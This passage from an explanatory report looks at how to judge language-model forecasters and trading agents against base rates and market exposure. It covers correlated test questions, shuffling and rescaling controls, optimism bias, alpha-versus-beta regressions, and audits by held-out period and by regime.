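Developers can also give a model base rates and test what it adds to them. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) did this in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* with a system called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. As the system searches for evidence, it updates a written summary of its beliefs, which includes a probability and the evidence on each side. Murphy tested it on 400 questions. For the 200 from forecasting sites, the prompt included the current crowd forecast. The other 200 were based on regularly updated data,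 such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date, and for these the prompt included the base rate for that source and type of question.

One baseline in the comparison used no language model and repeated those crowd forecasts and base rates. Murphy reports results on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50. On the data questions, the base rates alone scored 58.3 and the full system 62.7, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.174 and 0.139. Base rates by source and type therefore achieved about two thirds of the system's improvement over always forecasting 50%. Including them in the system's prompt, however, had a negligible effect, because its searches found better data.

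Of the four systems compared, only Murphy's beat the baseline overall by a statistically significant margin. Another, Foresight-32B, comes from Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind *Future-as-Label*, and apparently uses the same kind of outcome training. It took part in only one of the two rounds, where it scored 69.3 overall against the baseline's 70.8. This result gives no sign that Foresight-32B added anything to published prices and base rates, though the difference was not significant and so doesn't show that it was worse than the baseline.

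An openly stated rate is also easier to correct than one stored in a model's weights. In one of Murphy's examples, the question was whether the website WorldAtlas would start calling the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" by July 2025. One run started from a stated base rate of less than 1% for successful attempts to rename places, and forecast 5%. It raised the forecast to 65% after finding that the US president had ordered the change, then settled on 28% because the site's maps seemed to need manual updating. The question resolved no. A reader can see which reference class the system started from and when it stopped relying on it.

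### Questions that share a cause

These test scores also depend on how many independent events the questions cover. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025, such as whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster who considers the election even estimates each probability under both winners and takes the average. A forecaster who assumes one winner has a 50% chance of an excellent score on the whole set. If researchers compare many models whose forecasts lean toward different winners, the top model may rank first only because its forecasts leaned toward the candidate who won.

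In their simplified version, a hidden fair coin toss decides whether every later flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. A forecaster who always says two thirds gets an expected Brier score of 0.222 if that is the true chance and 0.333 if it isn't, for an average of 0.278. The honest forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, which is better than that average. Yet if another forecaster always says one third, one of these two biased forecasters will almost certainly win any long contest.

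A standard formula shows how much information such questions contain. If every pair of outcomes has correlation r, the average of n outcomes is as uncertain as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 questions carry the information of about 20, and 10,000 questions carry hardly any more, because the figure can never exceed 1/r. In the coin example r is 1/9, so 1,000 flips are worth about nine.

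If 30% of questions resolve yes in the long run, even a correlation of 0.05 means that the yes rate for a whole period typically differs from 30% by about 10 percentage points.

Much smaller correlations would change the conclusions of the 2025 experiment. The best model's advantage over o1 was significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level, in a test that apparently treated the 1,265 questions as independent. A correlation of 0.001 between the question-by-question differences in score would multiply the standard error by 1.5, and the advantage would no longer be significant. If the prices were right and the bets independent, luck would give the trading profit a standard deviation of about $14, so a $52 profit would be very hard to explain by chance. With a correlation of 0.01 between the bets, the standard deviation would be $51.

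Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this shared luck, but not the part that comes from base rates. If one model always forecasts 30% and another always forecasts 50%, the difference between their scores on a question depends only on whether it resolves yes, so the differences are exactly as correlated across questions as the outcomes are.

Training on earlier events makes later scores harder to interpret. Paleka and colleagues point out that when a model reaches a new question, its weights contain information about the outcomes of earlier ones. A good forecast may therefore come from knowing recent events rather than from a better forecasting method. In the coin example, a model trained on the first 500 flips would learn which way the hidden toss went and score about 0.222 on the next 500, but that knowledge would not help it predict the next hidden toss. The 14-billion-parameter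 model received similar feedback on thousands of recent questions, and o1 did not.

Training on questions in date order keeps later outcomes from helping with earlier forecasts. Paleka and colleagues object that this teaches a model to forecast only a short way ahead, because its training always includes the latest outcomes. The order also has to follow the questions' resolution dates. In *Future-as-Label*, the last training forecasts date from 30 January 2025 and the test forecasts begin on 1 February. Some questions took several weeks to resolve, so the training rewards may have included outcomes that came after the first test forecasts.

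Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods and moving the forecast date each time, so that an event such as the 2024 election is still undecided in only one of them. If outcomes within a period have a correlation of 0.05 and outcomes in different periods are independent, 1,000 questions spread evenly over five periods carry as much information as about 91 independent questions, compared with about 20 if all 1,000 come from a single period.

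## Language models that forecast stocks and trade

Stock markets produce resolved outcomes much faster than forecasting sites, because every listed company has a new return each trading day. But most share prices rise and fall with the market, so a model that usually predicts gains, like the trading rule that always holds shares, tends to do well when the market rises and badly when it falls.

### Training on returns from 2011 to 2023

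In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to forecast the returns of companies in the S&P 500 (an index of 500 large US companies). They built a sandbox (a closed environment) whose tools return only prices, technical indicators and news from before a chosen date. Each task names a company, a decision date and a horizon of one to 126 trading days. The model chooses which data to look up, then forecasts the return as a single number.

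A forecast in the wrong direction scores zero. If the direction is right, the score is 200 times the smaller of the predicted and actual moves, divided by their sum. When a share rises 5%, a forecast of +3% scores 200 × 3/8, or 75 points, and a forecast of +0.5% scores about 18.

The models first learned to imitate 3,631 worked examples, then trained by reinforcement learning with this score as the reward. All training outcomes date from before 2024, and the 396 test tasks have decision dates from May 2025 to June 2026.

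| Model | Predicted gains | Direction right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B before training | 76% | 65.1% | 24.0 |
| 8B after training | 55% | 72.1% | 47.0 |
| 30B before training | 72% | 67.9% | 27.4 |
| 30B after training | 54% | 78.3% | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 69% | 78.2% | 45.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 79.4% | 48.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 81.6% | 52.4 |

Prices rose in 51% of the test tasks, but the untrained models and the three leading ones predicted gains far more often than that. Training seems to have corrected this, as the trained models predicted gains in 54% and 55% of the test tasks. They may have learned to judge how often shares were rising, or they may have copied the rate from the training tasks, where prices rose 54% of the time. Both would have produced the same figures, because the training and test rates were practically the same. With 396 tasks, chance alone typically moves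 the share of rises by 2.5 percentage points. A test period in which only a third of shares rose could have shown which explanation was right.

Matching the rate of rises is also less of an achievement than it sounds. A forecaster who knows only that 54% of shares rise will get the direction right most often by always predicting a gain. In this test, that would have been right 51% of the time, while predicting gains at random in 54% of tasks would have been right 50.1% of the time.

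The shares of rises and falls that each model identified, which can be calculated from the table, are more informative. Before training, the 8B model correctly predicted about 90% of the rises and 39% of the falls. Afterwards it predicted 77% of the rises and 67% of the falls. Some of this change required only a higher threshold for predicting a gain. If the model's evidence followed bell curves of equal width for rises and falls, raising the threshold alone would have increased its accuracy on direction from 65% to about 69%. The remaining three points, up to 72%, would then reflect a better ability to tell rises from falls. By the same calculation, about three points of the 30B model's improvement came from a weaker lean towards predicting gains and seven from a better ability to tell rises from falls.

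### What rescaling and shuffling remove

Little of the improvement in the scores came from predicting direction better. Guo and colleagues calculate that about 85% of the 8B model's gain came from forecasting moves of more realistic sizes. Before training, its typical forecast was about a seventh as large as the actual move. Small forecasts are reasonable for minimising squared error, because returns are hard to predict and average close to zero over short horizons, but this score rewards matching the size of the move. A model can therefore gain a lot by learning how far shares usually move in a day or in six months, which is knowledge about the period, much like a base rate.

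Guo and colleagues ran two controls that help separate this knowledge from knowledge about individual cases. In the table, size agreement is the average score on tasks where the direction was right.

| 8B forecasts | Direction right | Size agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.1% | 36.8 | 24.0 |
| Untrained, one multiplier for all | 65.1% | 48.5 | 31.6 |
| Untrained, one multiplier per horizon | 65.1% | 52.5 | 34.2 |
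| Trained, shuffled within each horizon | 51.2% | 55.3 | 28.3 |
| Trained | 72.1% | 65.2 | 47.0 |

Rescaling multiplies the untrained model's forecasts by a constant chosen on separate validation tasks. With one constant per horizon, the score rises from 24.0 to 34.2, so enlarging the forecasts accounts for 10.2 of the 23 points that training added. Rescaling doesn't correct the untrained model's lean towards predicting gains, because multiplying a forecast by a positive number never changes its direction. The other 12.8 points therefore include whatever the trained model gained by predicting fewer rises.

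Shuffling exchanges the trained model's forecasts among tasks with the same horizon. This preserves the share of predicted gains and the mix of forecast sizes, but the forecasts are no longer matched to their companies and dates. The shuffled forecasts score 28.3 from knowledge of the period as a whole. The other 18.7 points of the trained model's score depend on matching forecasts to the right companies and dates.

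The shuffled forecasts also beat the untrained model's forecasts, 28.3 to 24.0, even though the untrained model had researched each company and the shuffled forecasts had been made for different companies. An evaluator who saw only those two scores would have preferred the shuffled forecasts, which barely distinguished one case from another.

At most part of the 18.7 points reflects knowledge of which companies will do well. Some shares are more volatile than others in almost any period, so a model that uses each share's past volatility will better forecast the size of its moves, even if it can't predict their direction. Shuffling forecasts between tasks removes that advantage too. It also mixes decision dates, which removes any advantage from distinguishing months when the whole market rose from months when it fell. Hamill and Juras found a similar effect when they pooled islands with different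 climates. Exchanging forecasts only between tasks with the same date and horizon would preserve the market-wide part, but the test contains few such pairs because its 396 tasks are spread over 14 months and eight horizons.

### Scores on unselected tasks

Guo and colleagues kept a task in the main test only if the evidence available on the decision date supported the move that followed. They hid the outcome from the forecasting model but used it to choose the tasks, as Ye and colleagues did with their Polymarket questions.

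For March to June 2026, Guo and colleagues also tested the models on all 412 candidate tasks, of which only 130 had passed the screen. The 30B model's score fell from 54.2 to 35.2, still the highest. The 8B model's score fell from 46.5 to 25.9, below the 28.3 of a momentum rule, which assumes that recent price trends will continue. On the 282 tasks that had failed, these averages imply scores of about 26 for the 30B model, 22 for the momentum rule and 16 for the 8B model.

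Low scores on those tasks are expected because the evidence in many of them must have pointed to the wrong outcome, but a real investor would face them too. The 8B model's score of 25.9 is also lower than the 28.3 its shuffled forecasts scored on the screened tasks. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that little of the model's case-specific advantage remains without the screen. Running the shuffling control on all 412 candidates would settle the question.

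The leading models' scores fell roughly 15 to 45 points between the first and last test periods, while the momentum rule stayed near 42 and the trained models lost only two or three points. The leading models all appeared between June and August 2026, so leakage may have raised their earlier scores. Their directional accuracy in the first table may therefore overstate how well they forecast.

### Why untrained models expect gains

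One explanation for the optimism is that the models learned from text written mostly while share prices were rising. The available evidence shows that training text matters, but not that rising prices are responsible. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites research by Cao and colleagues in which US-trained models gave more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms. It cites a gap in the models' training data about those firms as the explanation, which is a different problem from having too much text written while prices were rising.

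Another possibility is that language models are optimistic about most things. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested this with 60 everyday situations, such as a person taking an exam. They asked each model for the chance of success and, separately, for the chance of failure, both out of 100. Their measure of optimism is

success estimate − (100 − failure estimate)

A model that gives success 70 and failure 45 scores 70 − (100 − 45) = 15. Fourteen of the 16 models were optimistic, with average scores from 4.2 to 16.6. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were pessimistic, with average scores of −5.1 and −7.7.

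A model can also get a positive score by overstating the chance of whatever the question mentions, so the measure doesn't always isolate optimism. GPT-5.4-mini showed this pattern. Its estimates averaged above 50 for both success and failure, and they can't all be right because the two outcomes exclude each other.

In 15 further situations, the question stated the base rate, for example an acceptance rate of 25%. Every model repeated the stated figure, and the bias disappeared. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the bias arises when a model has to estimate a probability itself. Repeating a number from the question is much easier than forecasting a return, so this result does not show that telling a model how often shares rise would remove its optimism about them.

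Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4 between five and ten years of monthly returns for unnamed stocks and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They tested 10,000 combinations of stock and month between 1926 and 2023. The past returns averaged 1.4% a month and the next month's actual returns averaged 1.15%, but the forecasts averaged 2.2%. GPT-4 could have calculated a base rate from the returns it was given, yet its forecasts were still too high on average. It rarely forecast a loss, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training text that expected returns should not be negative. That assumption is reasonable for a share's average return, but it makes a model almost unable to predict falls.

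A general lean toward optimism also explains some models' forecasts better than others'. Post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model to respond as an assistant, lowered the optimism score of Qwen3-8B from 16.1 to 2.1, which is nearly neutral, but raised the score of a small Gemma 2 model from −17.5 to 36.0. Guo and colleagues apparently built their 8B forecaster on Qwen3-8B, and before they trained it, it predicted gains more often than any other model they tested. Its optimism about shares therefore probably came from something more specific than general optimism.

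The general explanation is more plausible for Gemma 2. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, found an internal feature of a larger Gemma 2 model associated with positive sentiment. When they turned it down, the model classified fewer company news items as positive, and the items it still classified as positive preceded larger gains. Researchers can therefore adjust the lean from inside the model, but the experiment doesn't show whether it came from pretraining or post-training.

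Models may also extend recent trends. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found that each extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised a model's forecast for the next month by about 0.39 points. Such extrapolation would make a model optimistic during a rise, but should also make it pessimistic after a fall.

Live trading calls show little sign of that reversal. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large stocks, mostly technology companies, between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three recommended buying it 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% of the time after the Nasdaq-100 index had fallen over the previous month. These figures leave out days when a model recommended holding, so they may miss some shift from buying to holding. DeepSeek's calls, counted separately,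 did become more cautious, with buys falling from 82% to 68%.

Almost all of Claude's calls were to buy, both in calm markets and after falls. In calm markets, 48% of its calls were right, and 53% of the stocks rose over the following month. After falls, 63% of its calls were right, and 62% of the stocks rose. Its accuracy improved by 15 percentage points because more of the stocks rose.

Adding more models doesn't help much if they share this tendency. The correlation between the three models' errors was 0.96, so by the formula for effective sample size, they were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.96), or about 1.03, independent models. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% that three independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached.

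### Splitting a return into exposure and alpha

When a language model decides trades as well as forecasts, its profit also depends on how much of its money is in shares. Financial researchers separate the two with a regression. In its simplest form,

agent's return − risk-free return = α + β × (market return − risk-free return) + error

The risk-free return is what Treasury bills pay. Beta (β) measures exposure, or how strongly the agent's return moves with the market's. Alpha (α) is the average return left over, which analysts often treat as a measure of skill.

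Suppose the market's monthly returns above Treasury bills are 4%, −2%, 3% and −1%, and an agent's are 2.1%, −0.9%, 1.6% and −0.4%. The agent's return changes by half a point for each point of change in the market's, so its beta is 0.5. The market averaged 1% a month and the agent 0.6%, which leaves an alpha of 0.6 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1% a month. The agent's four returns add up to 2.4%, of which 2% came from exposure to the market and 0.4% from alpha. If the market loses 4% over the next four months, the same exposure will lose the agent 2%.

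A fuller regression adds styles, which are groups of shares that tend to move together. Each style gets its own beta, and alpha is the return that none of the betas explain. An agent that buys mostly growth companies will do well whenever such companies do, even if it picks among them at random. Measuring an agent against its exposures is like scoring a forecast against the current base rate.

### Trading agents in three markets

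In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) applied this method to six language models trading 56 large US stocks. The agents traded through a bear market in 2022, the crash and rebound of 2020, and a rising market from January to November 2026. Every fifth trading day, each agent received prices, indicators and recent headlines and replied with its orders. It could hold up to ten stocks but could not bet on prices falling. These are the average returns in runs that hid the companies' names and the dates.

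| Portfolio | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
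| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

All six models beat the index fund by at least ten percentage points in 2022 and trailed it in 2026. The 2022 results alone would have made them look like excellent traders, but the agents kept about half their money in cash on average, which reduces losses when the market falls and gains when it rises.

Wang's regression included the market and three styles: company size, growth and momentum. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Wang also added up the absolute values of the parts of each run's return and calculated the share that came from exposure. The median share was 78%. In the four-month example above, the share would be 2/2.4, or 83%.

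The lack of significant results in individual runs is weak evidence that the agents lack skill. A single run covers about a year, and its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, so an agent would need an alpha of about 14% a year to be statistically significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes useful average skill unlikely among these agents.

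Alpha may also include losses from bad timing. At the market's peak in February 2020, the agents had 69% of their money in shares. At its low in March they had 14%, and by the end of June, after most of the rebound, only 42%. A regression with a single beta treats exposure as constant, so part of the loss from selling low and buying back late shows up as negative alpha. This may be one reason GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini had alphas of −8.4% and −9.2% a year in that period.

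Another of Wang's tests isolates the choice of shares. Wang replaced the stock in each purchase or sale with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. Like Guo and colleagues' shuffling, this keeps the general pattern of the decisions but breaks the link to particular companies. An agent with no skill would on average beat 50% of the random versions, and these agents beat 54%. When Wang instead replaced every holding in the portfolios and kept each day's weights, the agents' returns beat 48% of the random versions, so choosing shares within a sector had added nothing.

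All five models that traded actively preferred stocks with good news, but the news score in their prompts had almost no correlation (0.004) with returns over the next five days. In further runs with two of the models, removing the headlines changed the return by −0.3 percentage points (interval −3.4 to +2.7).

A written instruction can change how much of an agent's money is exposed to the market, and therefore how skilled the agent appears. In a test with a shorter list of stocks and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep half its money in cash. This raised its return by 24.3 percentage points in 2022 and lowered it by 24.8 in 2020. The average change over all three periods was 0.1 points. A developer who tested the instruction on a single year could have concluded that it helped or hurt considerably, depending on the year.

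Wang tested general-purpose agents that had one prompt, public information and no tools. The models ranged from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, so stronger models such as Claude Fable 5 might do better. The 56 stocks are those of today's largest companies, which makes returns in the earlier periods look unusually good. An equal investment in all 56 would have gained 40.1% in 2020.

### Backtests over two decades

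Earlier studies had reported that agents built on language models beat the market, usually in backtests of less than a year on a handful of famous stocks. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two of these agents, FinMem and FinAgent, in a backtesting framework called FINSABER. It covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the stock exchange. FinMem gives a language model a layered memory of past events, and FinAgent adds tools and chart reading.

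Some of the earlier results were hard to reproduce even for their original dates. FinMem's developers reported a gain of 61.8% on Tesla shares over six months. Li and colleagues tested it over the same period with two versions of GPT-4o and got gains of 19.9% and 5.3%.

Over two decades, holding stocks drawn at random from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time returned 6.7% a year, while FinAgent returned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. The agents did worse even though some of these years were in their models' training data, so leakage could have helped them.

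Li and colleagues' regression has only one factor, the market. None of the alphas was significant, including FinAgent's +6.6% on shares picked because they had recently done well. Even if that figure were not due to chance, it might reflect exposure to momentum, which a regression with style factors would have removed. Zhang's study shows how much the extra factors can matter. One of its trading policies bought on a combination of the three models' calls and sold on DeepSeek's. Its alpha was 4.9% per 20 days against the market alone and −0.7% with six factors, though the second figure leaves out calls from the last few weeks.

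FINSABER also scored the agents separately in bull years, when the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, and bear years, when it lost at least 20%. In bull years, holding the shares had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In bear years, the ratios were −0.28 for holding the shares, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

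This result fits poorly with the idea that language models simply learned their trading habits from a long bull market. An agent with that problem would keep its money in shares, roughly match the market when prices rose, and lose heavily when they fell. These agents did poorly in both rising and falling markets. Wang's also held far more cash than an agent with that problem would.

The regime results also have weaknesses. The 20% threshold apparently leaves 2008 as the only bear year in the sample, since even the 2022 loss was slightly under 20%. A low Sharpe ratio is also poor evidence of caution. Keeping a fixed share of the money in Treasury bills reduces the excess return and its volatility in the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change. FinAgent's ratio of 0.12 must therefore also reflect bad timing, trading costs or cash that earned no interest. Trading costs probably mattered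 more for FinMem, which spent five to nine times as large a share of its money on commissions as FinAgent.

A model can forecast optimistically and still invest cautiously, so the direction in which its forecasts lean doesn't reveal how it will invest. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 predicted gains in 69% of Guo and colleagues' tasks, but their typical forecast was less than two fifths of the size of the actual move, and a small expected gain is little reason to invest heavily. A model's leaning can also depend on how the question is asked. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama found that all seven gave more weight to opportunities than to risks, but six leaned towards doing nothing when asked how strongly they would recommend acting.

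Guo and colleagues didn't measure portfolio returns, costs or risk, so their scores don't show whether their trained models would make good investors. The momentum rule scored 42.0 on the same 396 tasks, not far behind the trained 8B model's 47.0. If the model's forecasts depend heavily on momentum, a regression like Wang's would count any profit from momentum as exposure.

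## Tests that can be run before conditions change

The shuffled stock forecasts and the regressions on market exposure used existing records, so nobody had to wait for a crash to find out how much of a result came from the period. Developers can run similar checks on almost any model trained on past outcomes before they release it. Each check depends on an assumption and misses some kinds of failure.

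### Comparing the model with the training period's rates

The cheapest test compares the model's score with the score a forecaster could get from the training period's outcome rates alone.

1. Sort the cases into topics, using only information available on the forecast date.
2. Calculate the outcome rate in the training period, both overall and for each topic.
3. On later cases, score the model, a forecast that always gives the overall rate, and a forecast that gives each case its topic's rate.
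4. Calculate the model's skill against both references, for each topic as well as for the whole set.

The base rate within each topic can matter more than the overall rate. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test set with 50 questions that each have a 50% chance of yes and 50 questions about rare events that each have a 5% chance. Forecasting the overall rate of 27.5% for every question gives an expected Brier score of 0.199. A forecaster who knows only which kind each question is scores 0.149, a skill of 0.25 relative to the overall rate, despite being unable to tell apart questions of the same kind. Someone who also forecasts every rare event perfectly scores 0.125. Recognising the kind of question improves the score about twice as much as then forecasting the rare events perfectly.

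The result also depends on how the evaluator combines topics. Measured against the topic rates, the forecaster with perfect foresight has a skill of 1 on the rare events and 0 on the others, which averages 0.5. Pooling all 100 questions gives a skill of only 0.16, because the coin-toss questions contribute most of the error. Hamill and Juras found the same uneven weighting in a second simulation of two islands, where forecasts were worthless on the first and good on the second. When they made the second island's temperatures more variable, the event became more common there and the combined threat score rose from 0.19 to 0.50, although the second island's own score rose only from 0.42 to 0.53.

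Hamill and Juras advise estimating the reference rate from independent data. A rate calculated from the test cases partly fits their chance variation, which makes the model look worse than it is. A rate estimated from only a few training cases is noisy, which makes the model look better than it is. With 20 cases and a true rate of 30%, either effect changes the reference's Brier score by about 0.01. It is useful to score both the training rate and the test rate as references, because the difference shows how much the change in the rate alone would worsen a constant forecast's score.

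Errors in recorded outcomes distort base rates most on topics where one outcome is rare. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that wrote and resolved 1,499 forecasting questions, with an estimated 4.9% of the resolutions wrong. If yes and no outcomes were both misrecorded at that rate, a topic with a true yes rate of 5% would appear to have a rate of about 9%.

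The comparison is valid only if the evaluator's topics are at least as narrow as the categories the model has learned. If they are broader, knowledge of a narrow category's rate will look like discrimination. A model that has some discrimination but still relies on an old rate, such as the autumn fever model, will also pass the test.

### Holding out whole periods

A random split of the records can't show how much a model depends on the period its data came from, because both parts contain the same mixture of periods. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the people who prepared the collection shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling destroys the information about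 how the data change from one source to another, which a developer needs to tell stable patterns from temporary ones.

Holding out whole periods preserves it.

1. Calculate the outcome rate for each past period, such as a quarter or a year.
2. Choose the periods with the highest and lowest rates before looking at any model's scores.
3. For each chosen period, fit the model to the other periods, leaving out cases whose outcomes overlap with the chosen one.
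4. Compare the average forecast for the held-out period with the actual rate there and with the rate in the training data.

Suppose the flu clinic fits its fever model to autumn patients and tests it on January patients. The average forecast rises from 30% to 37% because more patients have a fever, but the actual flu rate rises from 30% to 60%. The forecasts have captured 7 points of a 30-point rise. A constant forecast would have captured none of it, and forecasts can even move in the wrong direction, as the heart surgery forecasts did. If the clinic had instead pooled equal numbers of autumn and January patients and split them at random into training and test sets, both sets would have had a flu rate of about 45%, and a constant forecast of 45% would have looked perfectly calibrated.

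This test relies on the next change resembling one in the records. A lender with 20 years of data has 80 quarters but perhaps only two slumps to test on, however many loans each contains. Rates from small periods are also noisy. In a quarter with 50 cases, chance alone typically moves a 30% rate by about 6.5 percentage points, so the quarters with the most extreme rates may not be different regimes.

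A model's score on an old period can show how much its accuracy depends on conditions, but it is a poor basis for selecting a model or estimating next year's accuracy. If surgeons now save patients who would have died in 2001, a model fitted to current records should do badly on patients from 2001. Choosing the model that does best in both periods could therefore mean choosing one that doesn't reflect the improvement in surgery.

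Another version of the test avoids the objection. The developer chooses several past dates, fits the model to the data available on each, and tests it on the cases that came next, so every version has up-to-date data for its test. The mortgage researchers' forecasts for 1999 and 2000 were close to this design, and the model passed easily because neither year brought a large change in default rates. The method is informative only if some of the dates fall just before a change in conditions.

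Language models usually score too well on old periods because outcomes leak into their training data. The developer can still hold out periods from any later training on resolved questions, but should test only on periods after the original model's training cutoff.

### Retraining on a different mix of outcomes

A developer whose records all come from one regime can still create a different outcome rate by leaving out some cases. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Suppose a developer has trained a forecaster on questions with that rate.

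1. Drop questions that resolved no, at random, until half of those remaining resolved yes.
2. Retrain the model on them from the same starting point. Train another copy on an equal number of questions with the original mix, so that a smaller training set can't explain the difference.
3. Give both copies the same test questions and subtract the log-odds of their forecasts.

The correction formula for prior shift predicts how the forecasts will change. Randomly dropping "no" cases to raise the ratio of "yes" to "no" cases from 3/7 to 1 should multiply the odds of every forecast by 7/3, which adds ln(7/3), or about 0.85, to its log-odds.

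An ideal model's forecasts would also move by 0.85, so a movement of that size is not a fault in itself. It shows that the forecasts fully reflect the change in the training rate, so a developer who knows the new rate can correct them by changing the intercept. If the forecasts move by only 0.4, they reflect roughly half of the change, and the rest of the model's starting point comes from elsewhere, such as pretraining. If forecasts for some kinds of question move much more than others, after allowing for noise, a single correction won't be enough.

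The same shift in log-odds can change probabilities by different amounts. It raises a constant forecast from 30% to 50%. In the clinic, where retraining on equal numbers would cause the same shift, the forecast rises from 60% to 78% for a patient with a fever and from 14% to 27% for a patient without one. A forecast of 95% rises only to 98%, because the training rate matters less when the evidence about a case is stronger.

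*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) shows how closely real patient data can match the prediction. Its models used a woman's age, her tumour's diameter and the number of small growths inside it to predict whether an ovarian or nearby tumour was malignant. In the training set, 518 of 2,695 tumours (19%) were malignant. The researchers raised this share to 50% in three ways: dropping benign cases, duplicating malignant ones, and generating artificial malignant cases similar to the real ones.

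A pure prior shift would raise the log-odds by ln(2,177/518), or 1.44. The researchers calculated how much to add to each model's log-odds to match the outcomes of 674 other women. For ordinary logistic regression, this was 0.06 with the original mix, −1.50 after dropping cases and −1.32 after adding artificial ones. The forecasts had therefore risen by 1.56 and 1.38 in log-odds, close to the predicted 1.44. The area under the ROC curve stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 throughout, although a rise of 1.44 turns a 10% forecast into about 32%.

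Van den Goorbergh and colleagues warned against balancing the training data, which developers often do because a model trained on rare outcomes classifies almost everyone as negative. At a threshold of 50%, the model trained on the original mix caught only 31% of malignant tumours. Lowering the threshold to 19% raised that share about as much as balancing did, without distorting the predicted probabilities. The copy trained on the artificial mix is for testing, and a developer shouldn't release it unless the new setting has that mix.

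The test's main weakness is that dropping cases at random simulates only prior shift. The subprime models could have behaved exactly as predicted in the test and still failed when lenders stopped screening applicants. Retraining a large language model can also be expensive, although a developer who trains one on a few thousand resolved questions can usually afford to do it twice.

### Reporting signed error by regime

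Average signed error, the mean of forecast minus outcome, can be close to zero because errors in different conditions cancel out. A constant forecast of 45% for equal numbers of autumn and January patients is right on average, but 15 points too high in autumn and 15 too low in January. An evaluator can detect this by reporting the average separately for each condition.

In *Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting*, Chagas, Bento and colleagues (2026) audited forecasts of the size of price swings over the next five trading days. They used daily data for two cryptocurrencies and five exchange-traded funds from May 2021 to March 2026, reserving the last 15% for testing. For each asset, they clustered 64-day stretches of market data into calm, intermediate and stressed states. They fitted the clusters to the training data only, then assigned each test case to the nearest one.

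A neural network called PatchTST had an average error of zero to three decimal places over the whole test. In calm periods its forecasts were too high by 0.014, more than half the average volatility of 0.0255 in those periods, so they must have been about 0.003 too low in the rest of the test. But PatchTST also had the largest typical error of the 16 models, so an evaluator could have rejected it without looking at regimes. The LSTM, an older kind of neural network, is a more useful example because it was among the most accurate models overall. Its average error was −0.003, but its forecasts were 0.006 too low in intermediate periods.

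Chagas and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling blocks of ten days, which preserves the similarity between neighbouring days. For the 15 models with reported intervals, 11 of the 45 combinations of model and regime had an error distinguishable from zero. Chance alone would produce about two if the errors were independent, but models tested on the same days tend to err together.

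The evaluator has to define regimes without using the outcomes being forecast. A perfectly calibrated forecast of 30% is 70 points too low in every case where the event happens, so sorting cases by outcome makes good forecasts look biased. The same problem affects another of the audit's measures, which counts how often models forecast too little volatility in the most volatile tenth of the test, where even an excellent forecaster would tend to be too low.

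The state labels can also be misleading. Average volatility in the test was slightly lower in the "stress" state (0.0473) than in the intermediate one (0.0492), partly because cryptocurrencies made up more of the intermediate cases. Chagas and colleagues say that their states are specific to the sample and not universal market conditions. The audit can't measure errors in a state that never occurred, and it needs enough cases in each state to estimate an average (Chagas and colleagues required at least 30).

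### Simulating a break

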